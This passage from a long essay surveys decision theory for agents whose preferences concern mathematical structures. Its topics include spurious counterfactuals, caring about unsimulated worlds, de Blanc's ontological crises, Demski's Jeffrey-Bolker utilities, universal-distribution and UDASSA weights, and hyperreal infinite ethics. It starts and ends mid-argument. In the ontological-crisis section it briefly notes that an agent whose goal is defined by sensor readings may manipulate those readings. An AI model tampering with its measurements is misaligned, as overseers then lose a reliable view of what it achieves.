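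Using probabilities in place of proofs doesn't remove the problem. A commenter on Slepnev's first post imagined a world where act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. The agent is 99% confident that if it takes act 1 it gets 1, and that if it takes act 2 it gets 5, so it takes act 2. Both beliefs are then true, the first because its premise is false, so checking how often the agent's beliefs turn out true wouldn't reveal the fault.

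*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a similar difficulty with ordinary conditional probabilities. If the agent is certain not to take an act, probabilities conditional on that act are undefined. If the agent would take its best act only after cosmic rays had damaged its circuits, taking that act would be evidence of damage, and the agent might reject it for that reason. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of what would happen if a deterministic agent did something it doesn't do.

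This is a problem for any agent that can reason about its own code, including one that cares about a single physical world. It is more serious for an agent with preferences about mathematics, because its output is connected to most of the things it cares about only by logical dependence. The agent that cares about a physical world can fall back on cause and effect, although doing so has drawbacks in Newcomb's problem.

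### Caring about a world that nobody runs

An agent could have preferences about mathematical structures and still care only about the ones that exist physically. In 2014 Garrabrant used an imaginary conversation to argue for also caring about structures that don't exist physically. In it, A tells B about creatures, invented for the example, that have evolved in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule. The creatures have language and a civilisation, and one of them has worked out how to build a device that would destroy their universe. B hopes the others stop that creature.

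A says the results of the simulation are now secret, so B will never learn what happens. B still hopes the creatures survive. A then says the project has been cancelled, so nobody will simulate the rest of the creatures' history. B goes on hoping, and explains that the hope is about what the mathematical rules lead to if followed for long enough. Even if nobody had ever run the simulation, B would prefer that the rules lead to long and happy lives. A replies that such preferences are negligible compared with preferences about things that really exist. B answers that this "existence" isn't a real thing. B also cares more about worlds with simpler rules, and this preference is meant to replace the belief that simple worlds are more likely to exist.

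The secrecy shouldn't change what B hopes for, since the parent who has lost contact with a grown child also cares about something they will never learn. The cancellation is different because it means the creatures' future will no longer take place on a computer. On McAllister's view of algorithms that never run, nobody will then be happy or miserable, and there is only a fact about what a calculation would produce. Someone who holds this view can understand B's hope without sharing it. The dialogue shows that B's preference is coherent, but I don't think it gives A a reason to adopt it.

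B's hope also has no effect on what B does, because nothing B decides can change what the rules produce. Garrabrant accepted this in the discussion of the dialogue and used it to explain why evolution wouldn't have removed such preferences. We can change the example so that such a hope does affect the decision. Suppose a pattern in the grid computes the umbrella program's algorithm S on some input, and the creatures survive only if S returns "pay". The physical robot receives the same input, and returning "pay" will cost it $100. No machine will ever run the grid. An agent with B's preferences pays if it gives the creatures enough weight, while an agent that cares only about what exists physically keeps its money.

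In an online exchange about such preferences, Nesov's opponent compared them to spending one's life trying to improve Tolkien's Middle-earth. Nesov answered that people do care slightly about how things go in Middle-earth, even though it doesn't exist. The opponent also doubted that we can control abstractions. I can control whether an odd or even number of my eyes are open, but the opponent wouldn't call this controlling a mathematical function unless, say, a lamp lit up whenever the number was odd. Someone replied that whether a lamp is lit is fairly abstract too. I think the example mostly shows that we rarely have a reason to care how many eyes are open. We might care about the lamp because it could wake somebody up, and a fact about arithmetic could have the same effect if a machine depends on it.

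Another argument uses a distant digit of π that nobody has calculated. Suppose you could pay a penny now to save the people you love if the digit is even, and another penny to save them if it is odd. You would pay both. By this test you care about both cases, although you know one of them is mathematically impossible. The commenter who proposed the test added that if you had limited time to decide, you wouldn't want to use a decision theory that ignored either concern.

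This is good advice for anyone who can't calculate the digit, but ordinary uncertainty explains it just as well. You pay for both because you don't know which danger is real. If you then learned that the digit is even, you probably wouldn't pay another penny to protect your family in case it is odd. B's hope for the creatures is different, because B would still have it after learning that nobody will ever run their world. An agent can therefore have the preferences it acts on without knowing what exists, or even what is possible, though it may still care whether things exist.

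### Preferring one mathematical fact to another

If the creatures survive, their survival is a necessary fact, like the fact that 7 is prime. A preference normally compares different ways things could be, but mathematics could be only one way. It is therefore hard to see what it would mean to prefer one mathematical fact to another.

Ambient decision theory clearly defines what it means to prefer a fact that depends on the agent's output. Preferring that world() return 1,000,000 means looking for an output with that consequence and returning it. Before it acts, the agent cannot disprove either that world() returns 1,000,000 or that it returns something else, although one of these was contradictory all along. Similarly, in a deterministic physical universe, the laws and starting conditions already settle whether the robot takes its umbrella, yet most philosophers would accept that an agent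 in such a universe can still make choices and have preferences.

The two cases aren't quite the same. The physical universe could have started differently, so the robot makes the other choice in some possible world, but no possible world contains the same code with a different output. The answer therefore needs an account of what would follow from an impossible supposition, as Hill's argument about the drowning children did, and spurious proofs show how hard it is to give one.

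A preference about facts that don't depend on the agent can only be something like a wish. People also have wishes about the past, which they can't change either; we may hope, for example, that someone who died centuries ago didn't suffer. But the past could have been different, so a person who thinks a wish must be for something possible can accept this wish and reject B's, if the creatures do die out.

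"All of mathematics" may not be a definite collection. No set contains every set, so no set contains every structure. The usual axioms of set theory also neither prove nor refute some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Some mathematicians believe the hypothesis is still either true or false, while others believe that there are many equally good universes of sets and that it holds in only some of them. The designer of Dai's agent would have to decide whether to give it preferences about one universe of sets or several.

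Nesov's opponent in the exchange about Middle-earth warned that preferences about infinite abstractions would add all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. Nesov found this frightening too. He had hoped to limit preferences to programs, but he came to think there may be no way to turn everything people value into facts about programs before the agent starts deciding.

Any one agent is also limited in what it can define. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and the same holds for set theory. Dai's agent has a utility for each combination of sentences, and it wants the true combination to be a good one. In Nesov's form, we would define U as the utility of whichever sentences of set theory are true. An agent that reasons in the language of set theory can't state that definition, because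 it has no formula for "true". It can define truth for all sentences up to some level of complexity. A richer language would let it define truth for the whole of the old language, but not for the richer language itself.

Nesov replied to the general worry by saying that logic lets us reason about whole classes of structures without listing their members. The axioms that define U need to pick out only what the agent cares about, which might be a few universes and the people in them. I think this is a good answer, but it makes the proposal less ambitious, because an agent can then have preferences about any structure it can define but not about all of mathematics at once.

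Mathematical structures may also be too easy to find. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science. A structure consists of objects and the relations among them, and any collection of the right size can have any structure if we are free to choose the relations. Seven stones have the structure of a week if we say that the second "follows" the first, the third follows the second, and so on until the first follows the seventh. So if we say only that the world has a certain structure, we say little more than how many things it contains.

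Newman wasn't writing about preferences, and neither Dai nor Nesov discusses his objection in these posts, so applying it to their proposals goes beyond what any of them wrote. Suppose an agent wants there to be something with the structure of a happy civilisation. Any large enough heap of sand has that structure if we match the grains to people and events in the right way. If we match them differently, the same heap has the structure of a miserable civilisation. The agent gets what it wants whatever it does, so its preference gives it no reason to do anything.

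The objection is much weaker against preferences about what follows from a particular definition. B's hope is about one rule and one starting pattern, which together determine a single history, and Nesov's U has whatever value its axioms give it. Neither depends on whether we can find a structure somewhere. But people usually care about things like friends, children and diamonds rather than rules and axioms, so someone has to specify how to find those things in a structure. If the method is too permissive, it will find them in heaps of sand. Kosoy and Appel's test for which computations a universe runs is one attempt at a stricter method.

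### Turning a wish into a definition

Suppose our universe is a program that updates a huge array of numbers, and a designer wants there to be more diamonds. None of the numbers is labeled "carbon". The designer could define a diamond as a lattice in which each carbon atom is bonded to four others, and a carbon atom as one with six protons, but would then have to define a proton in terms of the array. If physicists later found that a different program described the universe better, the definition might not refer to anything. The designer would also have to decide whether a perfect simulation of a diamond is a diamond. Someone who wants a ring will probably say no, but someone who wants people to flourish may think simulated people count.

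This translation is hard partly because, as a commenter on Dai's post explained, people can use their preferences but can't state them in full, so a programmer can't simply type them in.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies an agent that already has a utility function and then finds a better model of the world. An *ontology* is the agent's model of what there is, and an *ontological crisis* occurs when its goal may no longer make sense in the new model. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms aren't basic or clearly defined objects.

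A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the readings are only a proxy for the changes the designer wants in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the readings.

de Blanc's alternative is to carry the utilities over from the old model to the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. An act moves the model from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations. The method looks for a translation φ that matches each new state s with a probability distribution over the old states t. The value of a new state is then the average of the old utilities:

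U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

To find φ, we also need a second translation, from old states to new ones. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an act there and translate the result back, we should get as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and states that φ matches should produce similar observations. de Blanc adds up the disagreements, using a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and chooses the two translations that minimize the total.

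In de Blanc's test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A simple search started from random translations and improved them step by step. It got stuck on several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave these matches:

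| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old one | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as expected. The last column uses the same matches for a goal that de Blanc didn't consider, standing in the second place from the left. The new middle place is then worth about half as much as the second. Whether this is right depends on why the designer wanted the agent to stand in the second place. If the designer wanted it to be one step from the left end, the middle place should be worth nothing. The method preserves a state's role in the agent's predictions, which may not be what made the state valuable.

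de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. It works only for models with finitely many states and the same acts and observations, and it requires too much computation for large models. The need for shared observations is a particular problem for an agent with preferences about all of mathematics. A new model of the corridor must predict what the agent will see there, but B never observes the creatures in the grid. An agent that knows how much it values people can't use this method to work out how much to value them.

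### Preferences without complete worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, suggests that we shouldn't start from complete worlds. Demski argues against *reductive utility*, the view that a world is a full physical configuration of the universe and that an agent has a computable function that gives each world a utility. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, this function has to be able to detect them in an arrangement of quarks.

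The alternative is the theory of Jeffrey and Bolker, in which each proposition, or event, has a probability P and a desirability V. If two events E and F can't both happen, the desirability of "E or F" is their weighted average:

V(E or F) = [P(E) · V(E) + P(F) · V(F)] / [P(E) + P(F)]

By this rule, "the robot leaves its umbrella" is worth 4, as before. We can divide "the robot gets wet" into getting wet before noon and getting wet later, and divide those events again. The desirabilities must satisfy the rule at each step, but we never have to reach an event that describes everything, because the theory doesn't require such events to exist.

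The agent can then have preferences about "there are more diamonds" from the start. It treats physics as evidence about diamonds, and a change in physical theory changes which evidence it looks for. Dai's utility function over combinations of sentences is already close to this, because the combinations don't have to be complete descriptions. The theory also fits Adams's account of actuality, because an agent that wants a proposition to be true doesn't have to mark a world as actual. An agent that also cares about creatures that nobody runs can have preferences about propositions that describe them.

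Demski argues that the theory can handle preferences that reductive utility rules out. Suppose you can press a certain button on any day you like, and you get 10 units of utility if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. No program can compute the utility of every complete history, because if you never press the button, the program will check one day after another without ever being able to stop.

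An agent that evaluates events needs only a probability that it will press the button some day. Suppose that probability starts at 1/2, with a chance of 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third and so on. The situation is then worth 0. After one day without pressing, the probability that the agent ever will falls to 1/3 and the value to about −3.3. After three days without pressing, the probability is 1/9 and the value is about −7.8. The agent can calculate these numbers without examining an infinite history. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent would press it on the first day.

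A critical reviewer of Demski's essay agrees that tying preferences to the best current theory of physics is a mistake, but denies that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory solves the problem. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent's propositions are written and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that such an agent behaves well. The reviewer adds that Kosoy and Appel's theory handles changes in ontology while keeping a utility function, although it has the odd consequence that an agent can't prefer that a program not run.

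The reviewer also thinks the button example is too easy. Suppose somebody picks a program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can calculate the probability that the button gets pressed on any particular day. But the probability that it ever gets pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. An agent that has to evaluate "the button gets pressed some day" is then no better off than one that has to evaluate complete histories.

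Demski prefers a version based on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit through bets. This would let it estimate probabilities that it can't compute, but the estimates could stay wrong forever. If waiting had some benefit, the agent might put off pressing the button every day and still believe that it would press it eventually.

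## Setting how much each world counts

The umbrella program's designer gave rain a weight of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4. So far it has hardly mattered whether these weights are probabilities or degrees of caring. Weather records can support such weights, but an agent with preferences about programs or mathematical structures needs weights for those too, and there are no records of how often a given mathematical structure is real.

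### What the weights could measure

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai lists four things that the weight p(w) could measure and finds a problem with each:

| What p(w) measures | Which worlds are real | Dai's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that w is the real world | Only one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and we know nothing about the process that decides it. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would also be very lucky to be alive. |
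| Belief that w is the world one is in | All | Before observing anything, we have no reason to favour one world over another, but the weights can't all be equal. |
| How real w is | All, to different degrees | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and again we know nothing about the process. |
| How much the agent cares about w | All | It seems arbitrary which worlds matter more. |

The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many possible worlds, and infinitely many equal numbers can't add up to 1. An *existence weight* is a world's degree of reality, which people in these discussions often call "measure" or "reality fluid".

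Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem for all four readings. The weights an agent has before it observes anything should express complete ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. One could reply that nobody starts out ignorant, because evolution has built useful information into our genes. But if evolution works roughly like a learner that updates on evidence, it must have had starting weights too, and the same problem applies to them.

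Dai leans towards treating the weights as a measure of how much an agent cares about each world, because this view best tolerates arbitrary weights. We usually ask people to justify their beliefs but not their basic values. Dai admits that the view may just add another hard problem about values to the many we already have. The view also doesn't let agents choose whichever weights would please them, because the weights are supposed to describe what an agent already cares about.

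### Why choices can't separate belief from care

We might hope to find out which reading fits an agent by watching what it chooses. But expected utility depends only on the product of weight and utility in each world. If we multiply the weight of a world by c and divide all the utilities in that world by c, we get

(c · p(w)) · (u(a, w) / c) = p(w) · u(a, w)

for every act a, so every expected utility stays the same. The weights may no longer add up to 1, but dividing them all by their new total only changes the unit of utility.

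This is why we could change the umbrella program's weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each without affecting its choice. With any finite number of worlds, we could make all the weights equal in this way and put every difference between the worlds into the utilities. Nobody could tell from the agent's choices between acts that we had done so.

To separate the two factors, we have to assume that some prize is worth the same in every world. We can then infer the agent's beliefs from its bets on that prize. Savage made this kind of assumption for all outcomes, but it is hard to find even one prize that satisfies it. *Probabilities are not the right concept* considers someone choosing between a dollar if there is no hyperinflation and ten dollars if there is. We can infer little from the choice about how likely they think hyperinflation is, because ten dollars would then buy almost nothing. Matolcsi's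 bets on a happy planet are meant to avoid this, because the planet would be so far away that nothing on Earth affected its value. Even this prize does not work for every question. If the bet is about how many alien civilisations exist, one more happy planet may be worth less in a universe that already has many happy planets.

An agent's preferences about the planet don't show which of Dai's readings is right. Suppose an agent treats a happy planet in world A as eight times as important as one in world B. It may think A is eight times as likely to be real, or it may care eight times as much about what happens there. Assuming that planets are worth the same in both worlds rules out the second possibility without evidence. The agent acts only on the product of how likely each world is and how much it cares about what happens there, so the designer can build it without choosing between the readings,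 but still has to choose those products.

### Weighting worlds by the length of their programs

The usual proposal is the *universal distribution*, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s as a starting point for prediction. We choose a universal machine, a computer that can run any program written as a string of 0s and 1s, and give each program a weight of 2^−length, where length is the number of bits. A world with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 13-bit program gets 1/8,192, so the first world counts eight times as much as the second. If these are caring weights, the agent would rather prevent an injury to one person in the 10-bit world than prevent the same injury to seven people in the 13-bit world.

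The total weight of all programs has to be finite. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if every string were a program with weight 2^-n, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. A common solution is to allow only programs that don't begin with another complete program. We could also give longer programs a little less weight, for example by making the total for each length proportional to 1/n².

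The weights also depend on the machine. On another universal machine, with different basic instructions, the first world might take 15 bits and the second still 13. The ratio of their weights is then 2^−15 to 2^−13, or 1 to 4, so the agent would rather help one person in the second world than three in the first. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, so if the interpreters have at most k bits, switching machines can't change a world's weight by more than a factor of about 2^k. This limit is reassuring when the weights are used to predict a long series of observations, because the data will eventually outweigh any fixed factor. But an interpreter of only 100 bits allows a factor of more than 10^30. As Matolcsi points out, there is a machine on which "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a very short program.

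The universal distribution also gives no weight to worlds that no program can produce. Matolcsi recalls a question from Dai about trustworthy aliens who say they have a device that can determine whether any given program will ever halt, which no program can do. Someone who used the universal distribution for their beliefs would have to be certain that the aliens were wrong, and someone who used it to decide how much to care about each world wouldn't care what happened to the aliens if they were right.

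In a comment on Benya's post about simplicity, Dai defended the universal distribution only as an approximation. Suppose a program of k bits can calculate how a person distributes their care. The universal distribution then gives any world at least roughly 2^−k times the weight that person gives it. A brain contains a finite amount of information, so some such k should exist for each of us. Dai thinks this is why an agent with universal weights can look fairly reasonable to us even if it has the wrong values. But the guarantee is very weak, because if k is a billion, the agent could almost completely ignore a world that we care about a great deal. Dai was wary of treating the universal distribution as a standard for what anyone should care about, and thought it might be a distraction.

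### Letting care do the work of belief

Garrabrant, who wrote the dialogue about creatures in an unsimulated grid, thinks these caring weights can serve every purpose that beliefs about existence normally serve. Most people prepare for the sun to rise tomorrow because they think a world where it suddenly disappears is unlikely to be real. Garrabrant's agent thinks both worlds exist but cares much more about the one with simple laws, so it makes the same preparations. Garrabrant asks how this differs from expecting the sun to rise.

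One might object that if all universes exist, our being in a simple one would be an amazing coincidence. Garrabrant replies that calling this amazing presupposes a way of measuring how common simple universes are, and that no such measure exists apart from the weights agents choose. The rescaling argument supports Garrabrant's claim about choices, but it doesn't show that expecting something and caring about it are the same state of mind. People who try to describe the difference usually mention surprise, which Matolcsi explains as a kind of lost bet.

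Another participant objected that it is unfair to care less about people because their universe has uglier laws, a worry called "physics racism" in the discussion. They argued that people with the same thoughts and feelings could live under many different laws. Someone who thinks complicated universes are less likely to exist can give them less weight for that reason, but Garrabrant had given up that justification.

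Dai answered with a way of treating everything equally that leads to the same weights. An agent considers all the infinitely long strings of 0s and 1s that one could feed into a universal machine. It gives half of its care to the strings that start with 0 and half to those that start with 1, then divides each half equally according to the next bit, and so on. A machine that has read a complete 10-bit program can ignore the rest of the string, so one string in 1,024 produces that program's universe. Only one string in 8,192 produces the universe with the 13-bit program. The ratio is again 8 to 1, because a larger share of the strings produces the simpler universe.

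Garrabrant accepted this and added that ordinary ideas about fairness don't carry over to infinite collections. If one universe takes 20 fewer bits to describe than another, it gets about a million times the weight. This would be unfair if the two universes had equal, finite populations. But if both populations are infinite, we can pair each member of either one with a million members of the other, so neither is larger until someone chooses a way to measure them.

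The answer shows that unequal weights need not come from a prejudice against complicated laws, but treating strings equally is not the same as treating people equally. All the strings that begin with the same 10-bit program produce the same universe. Someone who doubts that ten identical disappointments are ten times as bad as one could also doubt that these extra strings make the universe more important. Garrabrant noticed this, but suspected that the doubt makes sense only for copies within one universe. The choice of machine still matters as much as before, because the same strings produce different universes on a different machine.

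Some inequality in the weights may be unavoidable. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that a rational agent that wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some of them more than others. This is a reason to accept unequal weights, but not to base them on program length. The paper concludes that value must depend on whose point of view we take.

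The weights may also fall too steeply as worlds get more complex. Benya imagines that a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that all mathematical structures exist equally. If adding the voice to the laws of physics takes 500 extra bits, the universal distribution gives that world 2^−500 of the weight of the same world without the voice. An agent with these weights would have almost no reason to plan for the announcement. Benya, however, cares about worlds with one obviously disorderly event nearly as much as about orderly ones. He plans to act as though existence makes a difference until something like the voice occurs, and only then to act on the view that everything exists equally. Garrabrant felt the same way at first, but after thinking about it decided that maybe his own care does fall that steeply.

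### Where caring weights could come from

If these weights are part of our values, we should be able to explain where they came from. Slepnev asked whether evolution made us care about all possible worlds according to their simplicity, and if so, whether monkeys, fish and bacteria care this way too. It can't be a law of nature that every mind cares this way, because someone could build an updateless agent with any weights they liked.

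Garrabrant answered that evolution produces minds that think in terms of simplicity in worlds where thinking that way works, and that even bacteria depend on chemistry staying the same. Slepnev replied that bacteria fit their own environment, not a mixture of every possible environment. We can think of evolution as a learner that has already seen a lot of data. It would be inefficient for such a learner to build a mind that starts from the weights the learner had before seeing any data.

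Nesov suggested that natural selection killed off minds that expected strange things to happen just because they had never happened before. He noticed that he was relying on his own preference for simplicity when he chose this explanation over one in which magic in a weird world had selected us. In *Preferring Simplicity*, the economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) study when such a preference is useful. They analyse a game in which Fate chooses the process that generates the data, and the players' rules of inference may or may not favour simpler theories. Countless complicated theories fit any finite set of data but disagree about what will happen next, so a player needs some way of choosing among them.

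These arguments explain why we predict as if the world is simple, but not whether we believe that simple worlds are more likely or care about them more. By the rescaling argument, both would have led our ancestors to the same choices, so natural selection couldn't have favoured either over the other. This makes Slepnev's question less damaging to Garrabrant, because evolution gives no special support to the rival view. But evolution also gives no reason to think that we care about universes in which nothing like us ever evolved. Such care could at most be a harmless by-product, since it wouldn't affect anything we do.

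Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that Garrabrant had really held these values all along. He thought Garrabrant would once have said that all worlds are equally important, and would happily say so again if someone proved that simple worlds are objectively more real. Garrabrant replied that each world has just one weight. If there were an objective weight, it would replace the subjective one, so the agent wouldn't count simplicity twice. That is consistent, but most people don't treat their values this way. A parent who loves one child more than another wouldn't expect a discovery in metaphysics to replace that love. The caring weights look more like a substitute for missing facts, and Kokotajlo worried that we could protect almost any theory by adjusting our values to suit it.

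### Weighting moments as well as universes

Matolcsi reopened this debate in 2026 with a sequence of essays that begins with *Probabilities are not the right concept*. He first examines UDASSA ("universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption"), a theory that gives existence weights to moments as well as to universes.

Weighting universes may not be enough to make the agent's calculations finite. Suppose that for every n, some n-bit program generates a universe with 4^n planets. With a weight of 2^−n, each universe contributes 2^n weighted planets, so the total over all universes is infinite. If taking an umbrella helps people on infinitely many of these planets and hinders people on infinitely many others, the agent has no way to compare the two effects.

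UDASSA therefore divides each universe's weight among its moments, giving more to moments that are easier to find. If a universe's laws and starting conditions take L bits to describe, and the instructions for finding a moment take another M bits, the moment's weight is about 2^−(L + M). A moment that takes 100 bits to find counts about a billion times as much as one in the same universe that takes 130. The weights of all moments in all universes have a finite sum, so we can scale them to total 1.

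Weighting by description length deals with Boltzmann brains without counting them. Suppose that after the stars burn out, particles go on moving at random forever, and we number their arrangements in order. For a brain with N atoms, we might have to wait for something like the 2^N-th arrangement before a copy turns up by chance, and it takes about N bits to write that number. If all descriptions of length n share a weight proportional to 1/n², all descriptions of at least N bits share roughly 1/N of the total. A human brain has around 10^26 atoms, so even infinitely many Boltzmann brains would then count for almost nothing.

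A reader found a shorter description of the Boltzmann brain. We can first find your ordinary brain, then pick out the first copy of it in the chaos that comes later. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the copy counts about a millionth as much as you do. Matolcsi accepted the correction but thought a millionth was still small enough to ignore, especially as we can do very little for Boltzmann brains. The reader also pointed out that on some universal machines, the Boltzmann brain would have a shorter description than the ordinary brain, and that no amount of observation would change this.

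The finite total also helps with *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks you for five dollars and promises to use magic powers from outside our universe to create 3↑↑↑3 happy people. This number is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 and so on) with more than seven trillion 3s. You are almost certain the stranger is lying, but if value can be unlimited, a big enough promise will outweigh any ordinary doubt. UDASSA puts a limit on value. If buying yourself an ice cream, together with all the similar decisions that go the same way, affects 10^−30 of the total weight, then nothing the stranger does can affect more than 10^30 times as much. You can keep your money without working out how likely the promise is to be true, although you would still need to do so for smaller promises.

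Matolcsi then allows for chance by letting programs describe probability distributions. If the laws of physics contain a constant with endless patternless digits, no short program can produce it exactly, so under the original version we would suspect a hidden pattern. In the revised version, a program can instead describe "a number chosen evenly between 0 and 1", which is short even though most of the numbers it covers have no short description. Some simple distributions over time extend so far into the chaotic future that they consist mostly of Boltzmann brains. But hardly any Boltzmann brains see an orderly world, so an agent that sees an orderly world has almost no influence on how those distributions turn out.

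### Obelisks and summoned worlds

The trouble is that people can make themselves easier to find. Suppose the universe contains a trillion civilisations. It takes about 40 bits to pick one of them by number, but "the civilisation with the largest golden obelisk" might take only 30. Building the largest obelisk would then make a civilisation count about a thousand times as much, and a good party around it could be worth more than happiness on hundreds of ordinary planets. Other civilisations would have the same idea, and they might all spend most of their resources on obelisks. Matolcsi thinks in practice they would compete at something like calculating distant digits of π. They might agree to limit the race, but he expects some would cheat.

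This is a strange policy for any agent. It is even stranger if the weights measure how real things are, because the civilisation would then be making its people more real by piling up gold.

In another of Matolcsi's examples, a civilisation lives in a universe with simple laws that will eventually run out of usable energy. Its mathematicians write a program for a better universe that lasts forever, and add complete descriptions of their own brains so that they can live there. The program is extremely long, so the better universe has almost no weight. They can't run it either, because that would take infinite time. Instead, they print the program and paste copies all over their galaxies. "Find the most common text in this simple universe and run it" is now a fairly short description of the better universe, so the universe where they live forever has substantial weight.

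A reader suggested switching to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, which also favours programs that take less time to run. Matolcsi concluded that this wouldn't help much. As he understands it, the penalty depends on the logarithm of the running time, so doubling the running time adds only one bit to the penalty, which is too little to offset the effect of a large obelisk.

### Care without degrees of reality

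Matolcsi also doubts that there are degrees of reality. If the other side of the room were much less real than this side, he would notice nothing when he walked over there. The only possible evidence is that he exists at this moment, which might suggest that moments like this are very real. But he thinks that using this evidence would lead to bad decisions. People in barely real moments would wrongly conclude that their own moment was very real, and their decisions can affect what happens in moments that are very real. Even if someone could prove that reality comes in degrees, we would still have to decide whether to care about places in proportion to how real they are. He concludes that we might as well leave out degrees of reality and talk only about what we care about.

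That is close to Garrabrant's view, but Matolcsi sees no reason why care should follow mathematical simplicity. We could instead rank universes by how dramatic they are and give half our care to the most dramatic one, a quarter to the next and so on. He calls his own position "Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care" (OSAC) in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. The agent has many distributions over worlds and moments, each with a fixed share of its care. Suppose one distribution covers all of space and time, with later times counting less, and has a share of 2%. If an act raises the fraction of it that is full of joy from 0.002 to 0.003, the agent's total utility rises by 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002. If astronomers find that there are a hundred times as many stars as they thought, the distribution still gets only 2%.

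He initially places only about 0.1% of his care on mathematically simple worlds. But someone who observes a world like ours has little idea how to help the most dramatic one, so he estimates that about 99% of what he can influence lies in distributions based on ordinary physical facts. He says he doesn't care about obelisks and posters. His weights are only estimates of what he would care about after much more thought, and he is confident that the weights he would then reach would include a rule against "shenanigans".

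A person can reasonably say this, but a programmer can't write it as code, and an agent that has to act without its designer needs to know what counts as a shenanigan. The framework also has a version of the obelisk problem that Matolcsi doesn't rule out. One of his distributions averages over living beings. If another branch of the quantum multiverse is full of suffering, we can improve that average by filling our own branch with contented people, although this doesn't help any of the victims. Matolcsi calls this the weirdest consequence of his view and the one he is least comfortable with.

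He also worries that he can adjust the weights until he gets the answer he wanted. One of his examples shows how easily this could happen. Physicists have two equally attractive theories, A and B, and both predict a million worlds with different values of some constant. Every world can support life under A, but only one can under B, and B doesn't specify which. We measure the constant in our world and find it is 343,551. If we expect to be in a universe with many observers, we should think A is about a million times as likely as B.

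Matolcsi finds this too extreme, so he also cares about the average quality of life on the assumption that B is true. Suppose he gives a weight of 0.5 to inhabited worlds in general, nearly all of which come from theory A, and another 0.05 each to the inhabited worlds of A and of B. Theory B then accounts for 0.05 out of 0.6, or 8.3%, of what he can influence, and he bets accordingly. Raising the two smaller weights to 0.2 each gives 22%. Both answers seem more sensible than one in a million, but it is hard to see what would make either correct.

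### Adding everything up without weights

The forum post *PSA* (2026) suggests that we might be able to add up everything in all the worlds without weighting them. People had assumed that some kind of weighting was necessary because there are infinitely many worlds. The post objects to existence weights because they lead to puzzles like the obelisks, and to caring weights because they make probability depend too much on what we happen to want.

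The inspiration is Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which uses *hyperreal numbers*, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes many different infinite ones. Ord represents an infinite sum by the sequence of its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + … these are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and he calls the resulting infinite number ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω, which is twice as large. Similarly, ω + 1 is larger than ω, so planting another apple tree increases the total even if the universe already contains infinitely many. In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, Schmied regards this as the main benefit, because it means an agent's actions can still matter in an infinite world.

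Some sums don't have a definite value. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. To assign this sum a hyperreal value, we need an *ultrafilter*, a rule that determines which sets of positions in a sequence are large enough to settle its value. If the odd positions are large enough, the sum is ω/2 + 1/2. If the even positions are, it is −ω/2. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) notes that we have no basis for choosing a particular ultrafilter. Ord responds by accepting only the results that hold for all of them. These include many comparisons that an agent would need. For instance, adding 7 to one term makes the sum exactly 7 larger on every ultrafilter.

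A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on the order in which we add things up. Imagine an endless street where each house contains three happy people and one unhappy one. If happiness counts as 1 and unhappiness as −1, each house adds 2, and the street is worth 2ω. Since there are infinitely many people of both kinds, they could swap houses so that each house contained one happy person and three unhappy ones. The street would then be worth −2ω, although everyone would be as happy or unhappy as before. One of Schmied's readers concluded that we might be able to improve the world by making everyone worse off and moving them around.

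Schmied thinks we should expect this. When we rearrange an infinite collection, we match it with itself in a new order, and this kind of matching is what leads people to say that infinity plus one is no larger than infinity. Joe Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* (2022) had already pointed out that any theory of infinite worlds must give up some attractive principles, so losing one isn't decisive. But another reader showed how arbitrary the results can be. Compare these two series:

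- 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …
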